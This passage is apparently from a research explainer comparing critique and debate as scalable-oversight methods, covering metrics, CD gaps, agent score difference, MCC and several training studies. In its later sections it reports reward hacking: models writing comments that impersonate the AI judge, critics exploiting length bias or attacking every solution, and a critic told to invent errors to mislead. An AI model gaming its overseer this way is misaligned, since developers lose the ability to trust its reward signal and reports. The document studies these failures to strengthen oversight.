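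Their science collection has 191 graduate-level questions, each with one sound and one flawed solution. Experts, most of them with doctorates, checked the flawed solutions and rewrote many of them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-specialist, then marked the first wrong step. Five AI models judged the solutions and explained any error they found. One of the five, a Claude Sonnet model, then compared all the explanations, including its own, with the experts' notes:

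| Model | Judge accuracy | Flawed solutions rejected | Flaw correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | **76%** | **96%** | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 92% | **65%** |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 75% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | **96%** | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 68% | 31% |

GPT-4o had higher judge accuracy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but named fewer flaws. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost accuracy by rejecting 62% of the sound solutions, which flaw recall does not measure. The F1 score that Recchia and colleagues use for verdicts, which treats sound solutions as the positive class, also obscures differences in flaw detection. It is between 0.69 and 0.70 for o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, although GPT-4o named far fewer flaws than the other two.

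The last column probably understates how many real errors the models found. Even a model given the sound and flawed solutions side by side, with labels, matched the experts' choice of first error only 74% of the time. A solution may also contain several errors, and a model that names a later one gets no credit.

Explanations are hardest to check when the conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues collected 314 arguments that reached the correct verdict on a program for a faulty reason. The best model correctly described the flaw in 24% of them, and human experts did so in only 26%.

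These tests had each model work alone. Experimenters could also use the same collections to compare critique and debate directly. A weak judge would read each solution with either a critique or a debate, and the experimenters would record the judge's verdict and whether the critic or debaters named the marked error. Suppose the judge rejects 90 of 100 flawed solutions with either kind of help, but the critic names the marked error in 80 of them and the debaters in 50. Judge accuracy could be the same for both, but a person who had to correct the solutions would learn much more from the critiques.

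## Common scales: answer selection, incentives and training results

An overseer's verdict often decides which answers a model gets rewarded for, whether the overseer reads a critique or a debate. Researchers can therefore compare different kinds of help by their effect on the rewarded answers. They have tried picking the better of two answers, comparing what honest and dishonest AIs would gain, and training models and testing the results.

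### Picking the better of two answers

Saunders and colleagues, whose critiques helped labellers find flaws in summaries, also measured how well critiques work for choosing between answers. They compared three ways to pick an answer written by a model:

- **Generator (G):** take one answer at random.
- **Discriminator (D):** have the model write two answers and estimate the chance that each has a flaw, then take the one with the lower estimate.
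- **Critique (C):** have the model write two answers and a critique of each. A person checks whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. Take the answer with the less severe valid criticism.

G, D and C stand for the average quality of the answers each method picks. The differences between them are the generator-discriminator-critique gaps, such as the CD gap, which is D minus C.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. A random pick is then right 50% of the time. Choosing perfectly between two answers would raise this to 75%, because the choice fails only when both are wrong. If the discriminator picks the right answer in 80% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, D is 65%. If selecting by critiques does so in 70% of these pairs, C is 60% and the CD gap is 5 points.

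A positive CD gap suggests that the model can identify some bad answers but can't explain what is wrong with them. Saunders and colleagues found this gap especially interesting because people could more easily notice misleading answers from a model that explained every flaw it detected.

Comparing two answers to the same question also avoids some of the problems with accuracy. A discriminator can raise its accuracy on a mixed set of questions just by recognising which questions are hard, but this doesn't help it choose between the two answers. How often a judge chooses correctly is closely related to its balanced accuracy. If the judge can only accept or reject, and picks at random when both answers get the same verdict, its chance of choosing a sound answer over a flawed one equals its balanced accuracy.

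### The sign of the gap

Saunders and colleagues measured the gaps on summaries and on four artificial tasks, for which a program could check both the answers and the critiques:

| Task | What a critique has to name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A flaw in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT: set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds | A clause that doesn't hold | Positive |
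| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE: multiple-choice reading questions | A question with a wrong answer, and the right one | Negative |

Both the discriminator and the critiques picked better answers than chance, except when a model couldn't do the task at all.

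C gets an outside check that D lacks, so the negative gaps do not show that models explain flaws better than they notice them. Suppose a model suspects that one digit of a sum is wrong but is only 30% sure. The discriminator has only this suspicion to go on, but the critic can name the digit as a guess and have the checker test it. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this explained the negative gaps. They proposed replacing the outside check with the model's own rating of its critique, but did not try this on the artificial tasks.

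The terse and thorough critics from the earlier model, which have 60% and 90% flaw recall, show how much the check can matter. This is each critic's chance of leading to the sound answer when one answer is sound and the other is flawed:

| Who checks the claims | Terse critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| A checker who never makes mistakes | 80% | 95% |
| A judge who believes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones | 76% | 77% |

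A perfect checker rejects every false claim, so only flaw recall matters and the thorough critic scores much higher. With a fallible judge, the two critics score nearly the same. A high value of C may therefore be a poor measure of how useful a critic would be to someone who can't check its claims reliably.

The positive gap for summaries is also hard to interpret. As Saunders and colleagues point out, a discriminator might associate a labeller's writing style with flawed summaries. It would then pick better answers without detecting any specific flaw that could be described in a critique.

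The CD gap for summaries was about the same for small and large models. People picked better answers when they could check eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but their picks were still not as good as the discriminator's.

In another test, Saunders and colleagues removed the human check and had the model choose between an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one. The model wrote several critiques of each summary and rated their helpfulness. More critiques led to better choices, but the improvement seemed to level off below what the model achieved by directly estimating whether each summary had a flaw. The researchers took this as a sign that a simple debate, in which one AI answers and another criticises, would give a worse training signal for this task than ordinary human ratings. They also warned that the model's helpfulness ratings may have favoured nitpicks over serious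 flaws.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar difficulty in their 2026 Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a critic on another model's maths solutions, using the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing a weaker AI judge of the correct verdict. The two rewards are not directly comparable, so the experiment does not give a CD gap. The judge may also have been too hard to persuade, or too inconsistent, for the critic to learn from.

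### How much more a judge believes the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of whether oversight encourages honesty. They propose comparing how well an AI does when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for a false one. Their measure is the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log(judge's belief in the true answer when an AI argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when an AI argues for it)

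If the judge gives a truthful AI's answer an 80% chance of being right and a lying AI's answer a 60% chance, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities do not have to add up to 100% because they come from separate sessions. A positive score means the AI gains by telling the truth.

The agent score difference does not depend on how often the AI chooses to be honest. With the same beliefs of 80% and 60%, it would be 0.29 whether the AI were honest half the time or 90% of the time, while the judge's average belief in the right answer would rise from 60% to 76%.

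An extreme example is a judge who always believes the AI. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school maths questions. This judge would be more than 90% accurate on those questions. But the agent score difference would be log(1) − log(1), or zero, because the AI would persuade the judge equally well by arguing for a wrong answer.

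When two copies of the same model debate by arguing simultaneously, the judge hears both sides in one session, so the judge's beliefs in the two answers add up to 100%, and the agent score difference rises whenever the judge's belief in the true answer does. A measure of the judge's correctness therefore works well enough for comparing such debates with each other, but it is less suitable for comparing debate with consultancy.

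### A small test of the score

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each question came with the right answer and a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and three stronger models argued for the answers. Two of the three argued both with and without a calculator.

Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, the researchers reported a version of the score based on squared errors. By the formula they give, it equals twice the difference between the two beliefs, so the maximum is 2:

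| Help for the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no chance to ask questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, in which the judge can ask questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

(The ranges cover four versions of consultancy and four of debate.)

Debate did best, but the gain over no help was modest. A score of 1.24 corresponds to an average belief of about 81% in the right answer, and 1.42 to about 86%. The number of turns made no clear difference.

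Consultancy did far worse than the judge working alone. The judge believed honest consultants only 14 to 18 percentage points more often than lying ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate. The prompts may also have contributed. Consultants were told to pursue "the sole goal of convincing" the judge, whether or not their arguments were correct. The AIs that gave a single argument got the same prompt as the debaters, which mentioned an opponent.

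With so few questions and only one judge, the results mainly demonstrate the method. The method needs questions with known answers and models that lie convincingly on request. If today's models lie unconvincingly, the score will overstate how well oversight would work against a model with its own reasons to lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also suggest looking at the worst scores instead of the average, since a highly capable AI might need only one piece of vulnerable code to cause a disaster.

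Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research that measures oversight on another common scale, the success rate at a fixed skill gap between the overseer and the AI. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games studied, but the rate fell in every game as the AI grew stronger. A good score with current models may therefore not hold for stronger ones.

### Two critics with similar accuracy and different incentives

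The terse and thorough critics show how judge accuracy and the agent score difference can disagree. This is an illustration with made-up critics, and it uses the share of answers that the judge accepts in place of the judge's beliefs. Half the answers are flawed, and the judge believes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones:

| | Terse critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers accepted | 96% | 67% |
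| Flawed answers accepted | 44% | 13% |
| Judge accuracy | 76% | 77% |
| Score with logarithms | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| Score without logarithms (twice the difference) | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Judge accuracy is nearly the same with both critics, but the score that uses logarithms is more than twice as high for the thorough critic. That score depends on the ratio between the acceptance rates for flawed and sound answers. A flawed answer is 46% as likely to be accepted as a sound one with the terse critic, and 19% as likely with the thorough critic.

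The ratio matters when training a model on the accepted answers. Out of 100 answers, the judge would accept 48 sound and 22 flawed ones with the terse critic, but 34 sound and 6 flawed ones with the thorough critic. If generating more answers takes little compute, the second set is better for training.

However, false claims don't affect the ratio. In this model, they lower the judge's acceptance rates for sound and flawed answers by the same factor, which cancels out. The score depends only on the critic's flaw recall and how often the judge believes true claims. Suppose the thorough critic made 20 false claims per answer instead of two. The judge would accept less than 2% of sound answers and about 0.3% of flawed ones. Judge accuracy would fall to 51%, but the score with logarithms would still be 1.66. The model in training would hardly ever receive a reward, so it would learn very slowly.

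The version without logarithms is twice Youden's J, so it penalises false claims. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues switched to it to avoid infinite values, but the two versions can rank forms of help quite differently.

### Training a model with a critic

A more direct test is to train one model with each kind of help and see which gives better answers. McAleese and colleagues called this comparison the ideal evaluation of critiques but considered it too expensive. They assumed instead that helping people catch more bugs would lead to better models. They acknowledged that this could be wrong, because critics might introduce consistent biases of their own that a model could learn from.

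Early experiments on debate training didn't make this comparison either. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself about stories the judge couldn't read. They assigned the debaters their answers, so the model had no answers of its own to improve, and they still measured judge accuracy as the outcome.

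Kenton and colleagues let the model write its own answers. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. A common problem with this kind of training is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving its answers.

They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never learned during training. Each round worked as follows:

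1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solution's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critique's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, it gets 0.75 and the critique gets 0.25.

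For comparison, the researchers trained the model without a critic, and also with rewards based on the true answers. In all other cases, they used the true answers only to measure progress.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To track reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (correct acceptances × correct rejections − false acceptances × false rejections) ÷ √(all accepted × all rejected × all sound × all flawed)

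The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. A judge who accepts everything has an undefined MCC because the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers usually count this as 0.

GPT-4.1's verdicts on Mahmud's hardware designs give an MCC of (47 × 112 − 2 × 67) ÷ √(49 × 179 × 114 × 114), or 0.48. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy was only 3.5 points lower, but its MCC is 0.33.

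The MCC still depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are flawed, which falls as the model improves during training. A judge that always accepts 20% of flawed answers and rejects 10% of sound ones would have an MCC of 0.70 if 35% of the answers were flawed, 0.68 if 25% were and 0.56 if 10% were. Kenton and colleagues' model had an error rate of roughly 25% to 35% for much of its training, so the base rate alone could not explain a large fall in the judge's MCC.

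### Results with and without the critic

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined. The model learned tricks such as writing comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, these appeared in about 90% of its solutions, and by 60% they appeared in almost all of them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

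With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. These are the peak accuracies on problems that the model had not trained on:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic added 2.1 points, closing about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. They pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and made a single run with the true answers.

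The lasting accuracy probably matters more than the higher peak. Finding the peak requires the true answers, and a developer who had those would not need an AI judge. Without them, the developer has to guess when to stop training, and training too long without a critic makes the model worse.

Some of this stability might come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Both changes could have delayed reward hacking as well as progress.

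Kenton and colleagues also let the model rebut the critique. With the usual judge, the rebuttal did not help, much as Elasky and colleagues found without training. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it replied and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a critique was better than no critique, and adding a rebuttal was better still. The weakened judge with a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as the usual judge with only a critique.

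### Critics that learn to win

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards longer arguments. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost all problems. The word limit prevented this, but it also keeps a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict it.

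Even with the limit, the critic's habits got worse in some ways. It often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but rarely did so later. It pointed out steps that the solution had skipped, but also complained about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. One set of instructions told the critic to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions, but this made no difference in the end because the critic was rewarded for winning.

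In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case. They trained Qwen3-30B on competition maths, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as one of their judges. The critic learned to attack every solution, correct or not, in harsh and emotional language. When it had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution and then denounce it in its final turn, after the other side's last chance to reply.

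The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, and its accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps of training, but the solutions kept getting better. With the weak judge, the final model was more accurate than one trained with consultancy, though less accurate than one trained on the true answers. With Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the differences between the methods mostly disappeared.

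Wells and colleagues ran each method only once and spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems. They think this led Wells and colleagues to limit the model's responses to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to solve problems in shorter responses.

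### Better answers from a worse judge

Training can improve answers even while the judge gets worse, because training depends on which answers get more reward, not on whether each verdict is right. Wells and colleagues had the model try each problem eight times and compared each solution's reward with the average for that problem. If the judge rejects nearly everything but slightly favors correct solutions, those solutions will still tend to get above-average reward.

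Suppose a judge starts out accepting 90% of sound answers and 30% of flawed ones. Later, under pressure from a harsh critic, it accepts 20% of sound answers and 5% of flawed ones:

| | Early judge | Late judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy, if half the answers are flawed | 80% | 57.5% |
| Difference between the acceptance rates | 60 points | 15 points |
| Agent score difference, with logarithms | 1.10 | 1.39 |

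The late judge is barely better than chance, but a model would still do better by giving it sound answers. Because the difference between the acceptance rates is smaller, the model gets a weaker signal from each attempt and may need many more attempts to learn the same thing. The model's accuracy can therefore keep rising for a while even as the judge deteriorates, but it will probably rise more slowly.

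The harm from the critic's false claims also depends on what happens after training. Developers who only want the trained model's solutions can discard the critic, and its false claims may have done little damage. But if they want people to use the critic to check work, one that reports flaws in everything is nearly useless. Two teams with these different aims could reasonably disagree about whether Wells and colleagues' training succeeded.

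### Selecting answers as a substitute for training

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, studied the same question without training a model. Their method, developed at the research group Arcadia Alignment, extends the idea of picking the better of two answers:

1. An AI writes 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique.
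2. A weaker judge reads each exchange and estimates the chance that the solution is correct.
3. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers draw several critiques of a solution and keep the one that lowers the judge's estimate most.
4. To imitate a trained solver, they draw several solutions and keep the one that the judge rates highest after the critique.
5. They measure how often the solution they keep is actually correct.

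The main results cover 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote everything except the verdicts. On the programming problems with no critic, picking the solution the judge rated highest made the judge more confident but the chosen solutions less accurate, because the judge was so unreliable. Adding a critic largely fixed this on both the programming problems and the proofs.

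Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. To test whether the gains came from the extra text, the researchers instead gave the solver more room to think. This helped less than debate on the programming problems and puzzles, but more than debate on the proofs.

Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one did not significantly improve the solutions. It made little difference except on programming problems with rebuttals. A follow-up comment on the post suggests that extra critiques help mainly when researchers average the judge's estimates over many of them, which reduces random error.

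Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Gould and colleagues. In their early experiments, critics that did not learn along with the solver were no better than no critic, so they considered training the critic essential. Long training gives a solver time to find tricks that work against a fixed critic, while picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions may not turn up such tricks. Both results may therefore hold for the amount of optimisation each team applied. Gould and colleagues also couldn't rule out small benefits from a stronger critic, since their estimates became noisier as they selected more strictly.

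Selection can cost more than training. Gould and colleagues' procedure with rebuttals took about 52,500 responses and cost around $500 per problem, so 28 problems would cost about $14,000. Wells and colleagues estimate that one of their training runs, with a much smaller model, cost about $250. However, selection lets researchers study expensive models they can't train themselves and adjust the strength of the solver and the critic separately.

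### A flaw that the winning critique got wrong

One of Gould and colleagues' examples shows what this kind of measurement can miss. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. It used a formula that fitted the example in the problem but was wrong in general.

A weak critique tested the formula on a centre point with two neighbours. It calculated a true average of 6, the same as the formula's result, and concluded that the formula worked in this case. With this critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique tested the same case, calculated a true average of 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong. With the stronger critique, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

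The true average is 5. The walker's first step reaches one neighbour and the second returns to the centre. From there, the walker has an even chance of going to the unvisited neighbour or back to the visited one, and needs three more steps on average. The stronger critique therefore identified an input on which the program fails, but misstated the correct answer as 4. A programmer who changed the formula to match would still have a broken program.

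Under Gould and colleagues' measure, this critique is a success because it lowered the judge's rating of a wrong program. Anyone scoring flaw recall would have to decide whether a critique that identifies a real failure but explains it wrongly matches the reference flaw.

Training results have the same limitation. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to consider only whether the final answer was correct. A critic that correctly points out an invalid step may therefore get no reward, because the judge still has to work out whether the answer is right anyway, which may mean solving the problem itself.

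In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to convince the weakened judge of the wrong verdict. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed them and made worse decisions. The trained model's peak accuracy was still about the same as with the normal critic, so someone who saw only that figure would not know that one critic had been told to mislead.

### When the true answer is unavailable

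All of these methods need true answers or trusted human ratings for the final score, even when training uses neither. A computer can check answers to maths and programming problems. But Kenton and colleagues say oversight is most needed for tasks such as open-ended research and difficult value judgements, where a persuasive argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one. Success on maths problems is only indirect evidence that a method would work on such tasks.

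Saunders and colleagues scored their summaries with human ratings, but the labellers could overlook flaws. If the labellers consistently miss the same kind of flaw, an answer containing it will be rated better than it is, whichever method picked it. A critic that helps select more of these answers could then appear to be an improvement.

A better final answer also does not prove that a particular critique helped. Saunders and colleagues had their model revise its summaries with and without critiques. Revisions guided by the best of several critiques seemed better than a single unguided revision. But choosing the best of eight unguided revisions seemed to work at least as well, so some of the improvement came from the extra attempts.

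*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses two tests to choose critiques for training. A weak critic comments on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revises the answer. The first test is whether the revised answer is correct. A vague comment such as "check your algebra" could pass this test if the stronger model found the mistake by itself, so the second test is whether the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. The method keeps only critiques that pass both.
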